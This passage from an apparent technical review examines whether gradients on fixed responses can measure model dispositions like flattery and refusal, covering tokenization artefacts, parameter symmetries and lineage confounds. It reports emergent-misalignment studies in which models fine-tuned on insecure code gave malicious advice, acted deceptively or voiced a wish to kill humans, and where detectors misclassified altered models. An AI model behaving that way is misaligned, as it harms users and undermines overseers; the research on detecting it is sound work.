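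The two studies are compatible. Kazdan and colleagues computed the loss on every token of documents up to 2,000 tokens long, and tested only whether the same document was recognizable. Kim and colleagues computed it on answers of a few tokens, where little besides the format could contribute to the loss. A flattering paragraph is between these in length. The dependence on model size also makes it harder to compare models. If a small model's signature changes with each paraphrase and a large model's doesn't, the two will look different even if they flatter equally often.

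Sentences with similar meanings do not necessarily have similar gradients. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences in Llama 2 7B and found that the similarity of their embeddings poorly predicted the similarity of their LoRA gradients. This is only weak evidence that form affects gradients, since the low correlation could also come from noise in individual gradients.

### What influence scores pick up

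Influence scores also compare gradients, usually with a correction for curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring training sentences contain the property that a test sentence depends on. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, both with and without the sentences containing a given property. They kept only the test items that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, because the sentences evidently mattered for those items.

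Their test items came in minimal pairs, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". For each pair, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on the ungrammatical sentence from its influence on the grammatical one, and then checked the ten training sentences with the largest difference.

| Property | Best share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
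| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 51% |
| "Anymore" and similar words, which need a negation | 51% |
| "Himself" or "herself" matching its subject | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus model | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia model | 26% |

Sentences with the property scored higher on average than others, so influence isn't arbitrary. Most of the remaining grammatical results were partly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive pronoun but still links a boy with a masculine word. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten results mentioned just one of the two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. BM25, a standard search formula based on matching words, found the reflexives perfectly, so matching individual words is enough for that task.

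Gradients on a flattering response will probably mix several features of the text in the same way. They may reflect praise, but also poetry, the second person, or the word "wonderful". A positive average result doesn't show that they mainly reflect praise.

Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked sentences by their influence on only the correct sentence in each pair. This changed the ranking little for "there" sentences, question order and facts. For reflexives and words like "anymore", the ranking reflected the property only when the correct sentence was contrasted with its incorrect partner. This is a good reason to build probes in pairs, because a researcher can't know beforehand which of these cases a disposition will resemble.

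### Another split of the same string

Even two identical strings can have different gradients. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of characters or fragments, and they keep the fragments. In the vocabulary of the Qwen2.5 models, "The" is one token, but "T" and "he" are tokens too. The loss on this piece of a response is therefore either

−log p(The)

or

−log p(T) − log p(he | T)

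Encoding "The" as one token gives one error vector, with −1 at the row for "The". Splitting it into "T" and "he" gives two, with −1 at the rows for "T" and "he" respectively. The hidden state and probabilities for every later token also change, because the preceding tokens are different. Researchers normally use the canonical split, which the tokenizer produces by default. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that a model also gives some probability, usually small, to every other split, and that the usual loss ignores it.

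Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, directly measured how re-tokenization changes gradients. The half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B answered three-digit additions and earned a reward for correct answers. Dong and Qin computed the gradient on a batch of eight responses, split some tokens in two without changing the text, and computed it again. They divided the distance between the two gradients by the average length of the two gradients. For comparison, they calculated the same measure between the original batch and a batch of different responses to the same kind of problem. The ratio of the first measure to the second is 1 when splitting tokens moves the gradient as far as replacing the responses does.

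| Tokens split | Ratio, bare gradient |
|---|---|
| The latest possible token in each response | 0.27 |
| A random token in each response | 0.43 |
| The earliest possible token in each response | 0.61 |
| 3% of tokens | 0.34 |
| 10% of tokens | 0.66 |
| A third of tokens | 0.97 |

One token was about 4% of a response. Changing the split of a single token, then, can move the gradient about half as far as changing all the text, and more if the token comes early. (Early and late tokens may also differ in which words they are, so position may not be the only reason.)

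Averaging over more probes might not remove the shift caused by splitting a token. Dong and Qin tested whether splitting shifts the training updates computed from these gradients in the same direction from batch to batch. The alignment between shifts was 0.16 when they split the earliest token and 0.026 when they split the latest, where unrelated directions would give 0. With an alignment of ρ, the common part of the summed shift outweighs the independent part once the number of batches exceeds 1 + 1/ρ, which is about seven for the earliest token. Beyond that point, averaging mostly preserves the shift, much as it preserves the error of a fixed random projection.

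Dong and Qin prove that weighting the tokens differently doesn't remove the mismatch either, at least in a simple model. In a language with four strings, aa, ab, ba and bb, one tokenizer could have a token for each string and another a token for each letter, with each model just a table of scores. With the first tokenizer, a training step on "ab" lowers the score of every other string in proportion to its probability, so unless "ba" and "bb" were equally likely, the ratio of their probabilities changes. With the second, the step doesn't change the scores for what follows an initial "b", so the ratio stays the same. Whenever "ba" and "bb" differ in probability, the two steps therefore agree only if both are zero, however the tokens are weighted. The proof doesn't cover real networks, which share parameters between contexts, but in the experiments all five training objectives left a large shift.

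These measurements come from training LoRA adapters on one small model and one task, and the responses were the model's own, weighted by their success. When Dong and Qin trained all the parameters, the effect was smaller but still substantial. The ratio for the updates, averaged over six split fractions, was 0.51, compared with 0.76 for LoRA. A fixed response is not the model's own text, but its gradient is the same kind of sum over tokens.

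Unusual splits are also rare in practice. When Dong and Qin decoded sampled responses and tokenized them again, as carelessly written software might, at most 0.08% of the tokens changed. If every model in a study has the same vocabulary and receives the same stored token numbers, the split is just another feature of the wording. Problems arise with choices at the edge of the response and with models that have different vocabularies.

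### Leading spaces and chat templates

The most common choice of this kind is where to put the space before the first word. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423. If the prompt ends in "Answer:", the researcher can put the space in the prompt or attach it to the letter. The text is the same either way, but the −1 in the error vector is in a different row, and the model may give the two tokens different probabilities.

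*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models with the space left in the prompt and with it attached to the answer letter. Attaching it improved every model's accuracy on MMLU, usually by less than three percentage points, and raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B on another benchmark by more than 11%. The top-ranked model also changed, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the space in the prompt (82.3% against 81.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B) to Qwen with the space attached (83.2% against 82.6%). The study measured probabilities, not gradients, but the error vector consists of those probabilities, so a ranking of models by their gradients on "A" or "B" could change in the same way. The space also affects the first token of the response, and early splits had the largest effect in Dong and Qin's experiment.

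Chat templates add special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. These tokens come before the response and don't count towards the loss, but they change the hidden states from which the model predicts the response, and so change its probabilities. Each model family has its own template. Using one template for all models would hold the text constant but give most of them an unfamiliar format. Using each model's own template would mix the template's effect with other differences between families. So it seems best to run both and check whether the models rank in the same order.

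Models' behaviour is often less sensitive to tokenization than these gradients are. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on prompts from 20 benchmarks, split into tokens at random. On average, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93% of its performance, Llama 3.1 8B 88% and OLMo 2 7B 73%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) extended the test to 27 languages and reported average relative losses of 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. These studies changed how the prompt was tokenized, while Dong and Qin changed how the response was tokenized, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a gradient could shift considerably when the model's behaviour barely changes, and a measure of disposition shouldn't do that.

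Zheng and colleagues also found that the robustness comes from instruction tuning. Given text split into single characters, the base models of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 wrote misspelled nonsense, as if imitating a writer who couldn't spell, while the tuned models answered fluently. Researchers who compare a base model with its chat version on oddly tokenized probes could therefore mistake this difference for a difference in disposition.

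### Crossing models with wordings

Since no single wording is neutral, the remedy is to use several, give every one of them to every model, and measure how much the results depend on the combination. Take any number that a signature yields, such as the gradient's component along a trait direction, and write it for model m and wording w as

x(m, w) = μ + a(m) + b(w) + d(m, w)

The term a(m) is what sets the model apart on average over wordings. The term b(w) is the effect of a wording on all models alike, and it cancels out of every comparison between models as long as they all get the same wordings. The damage comes from d(m, w), the way one particular model reacts to one particular wording. If a(m) has variance V and d(m, w) has variance D, the reliability of a model's average over k wordings is

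V / (V + D/k)

With a between-model variance of 1 and a model-by-wording variance of 3, this gives:

| Wordings | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 0.90 |

If only one wording were used, three quarters of the apparent differences between models would come from the choice of wording. Repeating the measurement with the same wording would not reveal this, because the same model and text give nearly the same gradient each time.

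The researcher can estimate both variances from the table of results by subtracting each model's average and each wording's average from every entry, then adding back the overall average. The sum of the squared remainders, divided by their degrees of freedom, estimates D, here 3. Nine times the variance of the models' averages over the nine wordings estimates D + 9V, here 12. This gives estimates of (12 − 3)/9 = 1 for V and 1 − 3/12 = 0.75 for the reliability.

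Low reliability also makes real relationships look weaker. An unreliable measure multiplies the true correlation by the square root of its reliability, which is the effect that disattenuation corrects. If the true correlation between a signature and generated flattery were 0.6, the observed correlation would be about 0.30 with one wording and about 0.52 with nine. A weak correlation from a single wording is therefore poor evidence that gradients contain no information about the disposition.

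The nine wordings should differ in format as well as phrasing, though. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that much of the variation lies between classes of format, and more paraphrases within one format would not average that out. If the model-by-wording variance of 3 consists of 2 from the format and 1 from the phrasing within it, nine paraphrases in one format have a reliability of only 1/(1 + 2 + 1/9) = 0.32 as a measure of the disposition in general. With the same amount of computation, three paraphrases in each of three formats reach 0.56, and nine different formats reach 0.75.

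The same separation works for whole gradients. Kazdan and colleagues split a document's gradient into a part common to all documents, a part due to its meaning and a part due to its surface form. If the surface parts are independent, then after subtracting the common part, the cosine between the gradients of two versions of a document is roughly the share of squared length due to meaning. For signatures, the researcher would subtract the average over models for each wording, then compare one model's gradients across wordings. In the example above, their average cosine would be about 0.25, the reliability of a single wording.

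### Matched pairs

Averaging over wordings doesn't remove a model's features that stay the same across wordings. The between-model variance V therefore includes differences in lineage, size and reaction to the chat template, along with any differences in disposition. A signature with a reliability of 0.9 could still be measuring lineage.

Researchers can write the probes as matched pairs that differ only in the disposition they express. After the same mediocre poem, one response might be "The last verse is wonderful" and the other "The last verse is clumsy". Both should have the same format and the same number of tokens under every tokenizer in the study. Since "clumsy" may be a rarer word than "wonderful", each disposition needs several pairs with different words. In a multiple-choice probe, the flattering option should be "A" half the time.

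As with GRADIEND, subtracting one gradient in a pair from the other would cancel the model's probabilities at the token where the responses first differ. In the three-token example, suppose the first token opens the flattering response and the second opens the candid one. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, and model B gives them 0.1 and 0.45.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
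| Length of the error vector, flattering token | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| Length of the error vector, candid token | 1.31 | 0.72 |
| Flattering length minus candid length | −1.19 | 0.38 |
| Length of the subtracted vectors | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Flattering loss minus candid loss | −2.89 | 1.50 |

The subtracted vectors are identical for the flatterer and the non-flatterer. The difference in gradient lengths separates the two models, and so does the difference in losses, which needs no gradient. Researchers should therefore compute the quantity they are studying on each gradient in a pair before subtracting. This works for quantities that are not linear in the gradient, such as its length. For the component along a fixed direction, which is linear, the order makes no difference, and the probabilities at that token cancel again.

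Combining the pairs with the crossed design means writing every pair in every format. A threshold or classifier fitted on letters and sentences can then be tested on JSON probes, which were not used to fit it. Pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as British and American spelling, can serve as controls alongside the neutral responses of matched length and loss.

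## Comparing checkpoints and model families

Giving every model the same tokens does not make their gradients comparable. Many settings of a network's parameters produce the same outputs, and the gradient depends on which setting training reached, so two models can behave identically and have different signatures. Models that behave differently can also have similar signatures because they share a parent model.

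### Identical behaviour, different gradients

Some layers pass their output straight to a normalization step, which divides it by its own standard deviation. Multiplying such a layer's weights w by a positive number c makes both the output and its standard deviation c times larger, so nothing after the normalization changes. The loss is then the same for every c,

L(cw) = L(w)

and differentiating both sides with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), or

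∇L(cw) = ∇L(w) / c

*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) derives this relation for both normalization methods. If one checkpoint's weights in this layer are twice as large as another's and everything else is equal, both checkpoints give every token the same probability, but the first checkpoint's gradient for that layer is half as large.

Ordinary training creates such differences. Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives w · ∇L(w) = 0, so the gradient is at right angles to the weights. Every plain gradient step therefore makes the weight vector longer, unless weight decay (a pull towards zero that many developers add) shortens it again. As the weights grow, the gradient of a response can shrink without any change in behaviour, which looks like saturation. The loss distinguishes these cases, because it falls when a model becomes confident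 of a response and stays the same when only the weights grow.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, usually normalize the input of a whole block rather than the output of each matrix. In transformers, rescaling more often involves two matrices that compensate for each other. A feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix. If the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the block's output unchanged. However, the gradient of the incoming weights is divided by c, and the gradient of the outgoing weights is multiplied by c.

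If the gradient has length 1 in each matrix and c is 10 for every neuron, the lengths become 0.1 and 10. The cosine similarity between the old and new gradients is then 0.71, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Permuted neurons and rotated bases

The order of the neurons in a block is arbitrary too. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged but swaps the corresponding entries of the gradient. If one model's gradient over four neurons is (3, 1, 0, 0), a model with the same neurons in a different order could have the gradient (0, 0, 3, 1), and the cosine similarity between them would be 0. Nothing in training makes two models that start from different random weights put similar neurons in the same places. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that each feed-forward block can be ordered independently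 of the others.

Attention layers allow more freedom. They compare positions in the text by taking inner products between vectors called queries and keys. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that any invertible change of the queries' coordinates, with a matching change to the keys, does not change these inner products. The simplest case is rotating both by the same angle.

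In all these cases, a linear transformation T of the parameters θ leaves the loss unchanged, so L(Tθ) = L(θ). By the chain rule, if the gradient at θ is g, the gradient at Tθ is (T⁻¹)ᵀg.

| Change to the parameters | Change to the gradient |
|---|---|
| Scale a normalized layer by c | Scales by 1/c |
| Scale a neuron's inputs by c and outputs by 1/c | Scales by 1/c for inputs and c for outputs |
| Reorder neurons | Reorders in the same way |
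| Rotate queries and keys | Rotates in the same way |
| Apply another invertible matrix to queries, with a matching change to keys | Transforms by the inverse transpose |

Fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly and leaves the neurons in place, so models with a common parent mostly avoid these problems. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, give some idea of how much the common parent matters. They tested different pairs of small models in the subliminal-learning experiment, in which a student learns a teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers. They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how much the probability rose for those students.

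| Teacher and student (Pythia-160M variants) | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Training is a long series of gradient steps, so this suggests that the same text pushes unrelated models in much less similar directions. Unrelated models still picked up some of the preference, possibly because part of the signal is a simple statistic of the text. When the teacher's numbers were replaced with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, students that shared the teacher's base still picked up 40% to 92% as much of the preference.

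### Making gradients comparable

Scaling each layer's gradient to length one removes any factor that applies to a whole matrix. In the example with c = 10, it restores the cosine similarity to 1. It doesn't help if each neuron has its own factor or if the neurons are reordered.

A researcher could instead try to match up the neurons first. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) does this for the weights of independently trained models, using transformations that range from reordering to general invertible maps. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), Thakur and Khoury avoid this matching by comparing the product of a block's outgoing and incoming weight matrices, which stays the same when the neurons are reordered or rescaled. The table above implies that the same holds for gradients, because these transformations change the gradients of the two matrices in inverse ways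 and the changes cancel in the product. But the product still depends on the coordinates in which the blocks pass information to one another, and independently trained models do not share those.

Another option is to give up on coordinates and compare relationships between probes. For n probes, the inner products between one model's gradients form an n by n table K. Reordering or rotating the parameters changes all the gradients in the same way, so the table stays the same. The similarity of two models is then the cosine similarity of their tables,

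⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, used a measure of this kind. They made one table from a layer's output vectors and another from the gradients with respect to those vectors, then multiplied the two entry by entry. The result has the same form as the inner product of two one-token gradients at the output layer. They could not use each network's own predictions as the targets, since the average gradient would then be zero, so they flattened the predictions first. Fixed responses avoid that difficulty.

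These tables have weaknesses of their own. They ignore a common scaling factor, but not factors that differ between layers, so each layer still needs normalizing first. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) reports that comparing tables of parameter gradients directly between networks was "very noisy and sensitive". Perhaps most importantly, a table records which probes resemble each other, not whether a gradient points towards flattery. Suppose two models have these cosine similarities:

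| Pair of responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering about a poem, flattering about an essay | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Flattering about a poem, candid about the same poem | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Flattering about an essay, candid about a poem | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Model A's gradients group the responses by attitude, and model B's group them by topic. The two models' tables of pairwise gradient similarities still have a similarity of 0.80, because both tables include each response's similarity of 1 with itself. Leaving out those entries lowers the figure to 0.38. Answer format dominated gradient similarity at every stage of training that Kim and colleagues examined, so a table that mixes formats will look much the same for every model.

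*ABLE* reduces the gradient to one number per word of the prompt, so that models with different coordinates can be compared. For each token, Wang and colleagues take the inner product of its embedding vector e and the gradient with respect to e. If one model's coordinates differ from another's by an invertible matrix A, e becomes Ae and the gradient is multiplied by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, so the inner product is unchanged. To compare models with different tokenizers, they divide each token's score evenly among its characters, then add up the character scores in each word. This works for models of any size, but the numbers describe how the response depends on the prompt, not how training would change the model.

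The simplest remedy when studying dispositions is to compare only models fine-tuned from the same base. This limits the questions a study can answer, but it lets the study use the whole gradient.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes.

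In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients connect the insecure code to the harmful answers. They used two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral Small 24B, each with a version fine-tuned on insecure code. They asked each fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming and kept the answers that were clearly misaligned. They computed gradients on these answers, on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and on 6,000 matching examples of secure code. They scored each code example by its gradient's average similarity to those of the misaligned answers. The AUC is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one.

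| Gradients from | Harmful answers from | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The Mistral result is good evidence that gradients on fixed text can reflect a change in a model. The code and the harmful answers were the same before and after, and the two checkpoints share a base, so the rise from 0.431 to 0.865 must come from the fine-tuning. It is less clear that the misalignment caused the rise. The fine-tuned model had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, which may be enough to make their gradients differ. Repeating the test on a model fine-tuned on the secure code, or on the educational version of the insecure code, would help separate these explanations.

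Qwen's rise in AUC from 0.552 to 0.604 is much less impressive, because changing the model's size affected the AUC more than making the largest model misaligned did. Reddy and colleagues also ran the test on five sizes of the Qwen coding model that had not been fine-tuned on insecure code. The AUC rose from 0.507 for the smallest to 0.590 for the 14-billion-parameter model, then fell to 0.552 for the largest.

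The value of 0.247 is far below the chance level of 0.5. The secure example scored higher in about three quarters of the pairs, so the score separates the two kinds of code, but in the wrong direction. Random selection of code examples cannot explain this, because with 6,000 examples on each side, an uninformative score would seldom give a value more than 0.01 from 0.5. A different set of harmful answers could shift the value by more, since there were far fewer of those. By the same 0.01 margin, Mistral's 0.431 was already a weak reversal before fine-tuning.

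A reversal like this is a serious problem for a method that gives one fixed response to every model. If a researcher had used Mistral's harmful answers as the shared responses, the AUC after fine-tuning on insecure code would have risen by 0.43 for Mistral and fallen by 0.29 for Qwen. Two models with the same kind of misalignment would then seem to have changed in opposite ways. With Qwen's answers instead, the AUC would have risen for both models, by 0.33 and 0.05. Reversing the sign for Qwen would fix the first comparison, but only a researcher who already knew that Qwen was misaligned could tell that the sign needed reversing.

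Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and unrelated harmful behaviour is indirect and therefore specific to each model. Gradients from one small Qwen model still helped them filter ordinary training data for other model families, but that is an easier task.

### The same code with two explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) used the insecure-code data to test whether the prompt affects the gradient when the response stays the same. The ordinary and educational datasets differ only in the user's request. Giordani computed the loss on each response token and the gradient for the output matrix of the last attention layer, using the Qwen coding model before any fine-tuning on insecure code. After mean-centring, gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while gradients from different datasets often had a cosine similarity near zero or below.

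The gradient of a response depends on more than the response's wording. This is encouraging for signatures, but the educational requests also share vocabulary about teaching and testing, which could produce the same split.

Mean-centring alone can produce the negative similarities that Giordani interprets as opposing learning signals. Suppose the average gradient is (1, 0.2) for one dataset and (1, −0.2) for the other. Their cosine similarity is 0.92, so training on either would move the model in nearly the same direction. Subtracting their mean, (1, 0), leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), whose cosine similarity is −1. If Giordani's mean covered both datasets, the raw gradients may have pointed in similar directions.

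All these gradients came from one model. To compare models, Giordani used the probabilities they gave to fixed responses. One such response was an assistant's wish that it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. The instruction-tuned model gave this response a low probability, while the model fine-tuned on insecure code and the pretrained base model both gave it a much higher one. Giordani concludes that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes earlier safety training rather than teaching something new. The result also means that the loss on a harmful response can be similar for a model that lost its safety training and one that never had any. But a forward pass was enough to distinguish the misaligned model from the instruction-tuned model it came from.

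### Lineage as a rival explanation

A signature that seems to detect deception may only be identifying a model's family. Wu and colleagues' method, TensorGuard, sorts models by family using gradients that depend only on noise and the models' weights. They fed noise to one weight matrix at a time, used the length of the output vector as the loss, and took the gradient with respect to that matrix. They then reduced the gradients to statistics such as their average and spread, and assigned 47 of 50 fine-tuned models to the right family.

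The 94% accuracy somewhat overstates what the gradients contributed. The 16 numbers that described each model included its parameter count and number of layers, which alone reveal a lot about its family. The clustering also started from the known base models, and when it started from random points instead, accuracy fell to 54%. Still, fine-tuning changes what a model does but evidently leaves most of these statistics intact.

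ABLE's gradients are closer to a signature, because they come from fixed answers to real questions. Wang and colleagues used them to distinguish related pairs of models from unrelated pairs, with 87% accuracy, against 72% for a method that used only the probabilities models gave to shared texts. But the AUCs were nearly the same, at 0.906 and 0.891, and varied by about 0.05 between runs. The gradients also reflected what models had learned after pretraining. For example, two models specialized in mathematics, Llemma-34B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, came out close together although they belong to different families. A shared specialization is a capability, though, so a study of dispositions also has to rule it out as the reason two models look similar.

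*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes another fingerprinting method, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs alone and flags models whose estimates closely match those of a known original. Hiding a model's parameters would therefore not remove the evidence that it was derived from another.

A model's behaviour can also differ from what its lineage suggests. Thakur and Khoury trained some small language models from scratch to imitate another model's outputs. Their score, which compares weights rather than gradients, identified fine-tuned, pruned and compressed copies of the original as related to it, but not the imitators or independently trained models. A signature like this would group an honest model with its deceptive parent and fail to match a deceptive imitator to the model it imitates.

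### Perfect classification of training objectives

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) removes differences in lineage by using a single base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Paul made 38 LoRA adapters for this model and classified them by their weights, without using gradients. Ten of them came from ordinary fine-tuning on good responses. Fourteen came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight of these adapters learned to prefer harmful responses and six unhelpful ones. The features used for classification described the size and shape of each layer's weight change and how well its main directions matched those of the good adapters.

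The classifier separated good adapters from altered ones with an AUC of 1.00 and perfectly separated every pair of training objectives, but the test sets had only two to five adapters per class.

Perfect classification did not amount to predicting harm. Paul gave the models 330 harmful requests and had a safety classifier judge the answers:

| Adapters | Share of harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
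| Good responses | 11.2% |
| Reversed helpfulness preferences | 15.3% |
| Reversed harmlessness preferences | 26.6% |

The rank correlation between this share and the classifier's confidence that an adapter had been altered was 0.72. But that confidence was close to 0 for the good adapters and close to 1 for all the DPO adapters, including those trained to be unhelpful, which were barely more harmful than the good ones. The correlation therefore mostly reflects a difference between two groups. The groups were also trained differently, with ordinary fine-tuning for all the good adapters and DPO for all the altered ones.

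Among the adapters with reversed harmlessness preferences, the size of the weight change had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with harm. Longer training increased both, so the size of the change measures how far training had gone, and researchers can use it to predict harm only if they already know what the training was for. For the adapters with reversed helpfulness preferences, Paul found no clear relationship between the amount of training and harm.

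Paul also made adapters without any training, by writing a direction found in the model's activations into the weights. Some of these directions were meant to weaken refusals and others to make the model sycophantic. The classifier scored every one of these adapters as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. The adapters made the model produce incoherent text, so they are a poor test of sycophancy or refusal, but they show that a classifier with a perfect score on one kind of altered model can be completely wrong about another.

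### Models that share a base

The confounds in these studies suggest what a proper comparison would look like. A small change Δ from fine-tuning shifts the gradient of a fixed response by about HΔ, where H is the base model's matrix of second derivatives. The rest is the base model's own gradient, which contains everything the model inherited, as well as the wording of the response. Now fine-tune a second copy of the base in the same way but on harmless data. Subtracting its gradient from that of the misaligned copy gives

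g(misaligned) − g(harmless) ≈ H(Δ_misaligned − Δ_harmless)

Comparing two fine-tuned copies of the same model cancels what both inherited from it. If the copies also had the same training method, response format and number of steps, most of the general effects of fine-tuning cancel too. The remaining difference reflects the difference in disposition, any other differences between the datasets, and the randomness of the two training runs. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how large that randomness is.

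H depends on the base model, so the same change in disposition can affect the gradient strongly in one family and weakly or in the opposite direction in another. Differences between copies can therefore be compared within a base model, but not necessarily across base models. This is one possible explanation for results like those for Qwen and Mistral.

Pooling models from several bases can also hide a signature's failure to detect misalignment. Suppose nine of ten fine-tunes of base A are misaligned and one of ten fine-tunes of base B is. A signature that depends only on the base scores all of A's descendants high and all of B's low. Its AUC for misalignment is 0.90 overall but 0.5 within each base. A study should therefore report the AUC within each base, with equal numbers of misaligned and harmless copies. It should also fit any classifier on some bases and test it on others, using measurements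 comparable across bases. The number of bases limits how much such a test can establish because descendants of one model are not independent samples, as Thakur and Khoury point out for lineage.

Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) provides a nearly suitable set of models. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and a fourth on harmless medical advice. Using fixed pairs of aligned and misaligned responses, they measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the average log-probability per token towards the misaligned response. On ten pairs that they had not used to find the misaligned direction in the activations, the shifts were 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290 for the three misaligned copies.

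The medical copy had written all the fixed responses, yet its shift was no larger than the other two. Using responses written by another model may be less of a problem among models with a common base than it was between Qwen and Mistral. This evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of differences in loss over ten pairs, and gradients could depend more than loss does on which model wrote the text.

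The insecure-code data would allow an even closer match. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a base model on the ordinary dataset and another on the educational one. Both copies would train on the same responses, so a difference in how familiar they were with the code could hardly explain a difference between their gradients. Earlier results indicate that only the copy trained on the ordinary dataset would become broadly misaligned. The fixed responses used to compare their gradients should have nothing to do with code or teaching, since the two copies could differ on those subjects without differing in disposition.

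## Why a fixed response can differ from what the model generates

Two copies of one base model can refuse equally often but word their refusals differently. A probe contains only one wording, so it can give the two copies different signatures even though they have the same disposition to refuse.

### One refusal out of many

A model's tendency to refuse a request x is the total probability of all the responses that refuse it. If R is the set of those responses, then

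P(R) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every y in R

*Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (2025) argues that probability should be assigned to concepts rather than strings, because many strings can express the same idea. The probability of an idea is then the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. A probe that uses one fixed response measures one term of this sum, and each term is usually small. A 30-token refusal has a probability of about 0.1% even if the model gives each token a probability of 0.8.

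Suppose a model has only three possible replies, each a single token: the refusal used in the probe, a differently worded refusal, and a compliant answer.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the probe's refusal | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the other refusal | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Probability of complying | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loss on the probe | 0.13 | 3.91 |
| Length of the error vector on the probe | 0.16 | 1.32 |
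| Length of the error vector for refusing in any words | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Both models refuse 90% of the time, but the probe wrongly suggests that B hardly ever refuses. A training step on the probe would raise the score of the probe's refusal and lower the scores of the other replies. Complying would account for 83% of the decrease in A, while the other refusal would account for 90% of it in B. Training B on the probe would therefore mostly change how it words its refusals.

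The last row of the table comes from the gradient of log P(R), which is

∇ log P(R) = Σ [p(y | x) / P(R)] ∇ log p(y | x)

The weight in brackets is the share of the model's refusals that use that exact wording. The gradient for refusing is therefore the average gradient over the refusals the model writes. In this average, the probe's refusal has a weight of 0.98 for A and 0.02 for B.

A language model can give one wording far more probability than another even when the choice has little effect on the outcome. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003, a difference in loss of about 15 nats. When forced to begin with less likely tokens, the model solved the problems about as often.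 This result is about a capability rather than a disposition, but the first word of a refusal could matter just as little to the outcome.

### Likelihoods and generated answers

Direct comparisons between likelihoods and generated text mostly concern capabilities. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the probabilities of the first answer token heavily misrepresented the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote to multiple-choice questions. In *daVinci-LLM* (2026), OLMo-2-7B scored slightly higher than Qwen-2.5-3B on giving the correct answer the highest likelihood, but lower when the models had to write the answer. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found a large likelihood gap between two models adapted to Nepali in Latin script, although their generated texts scored about the same.

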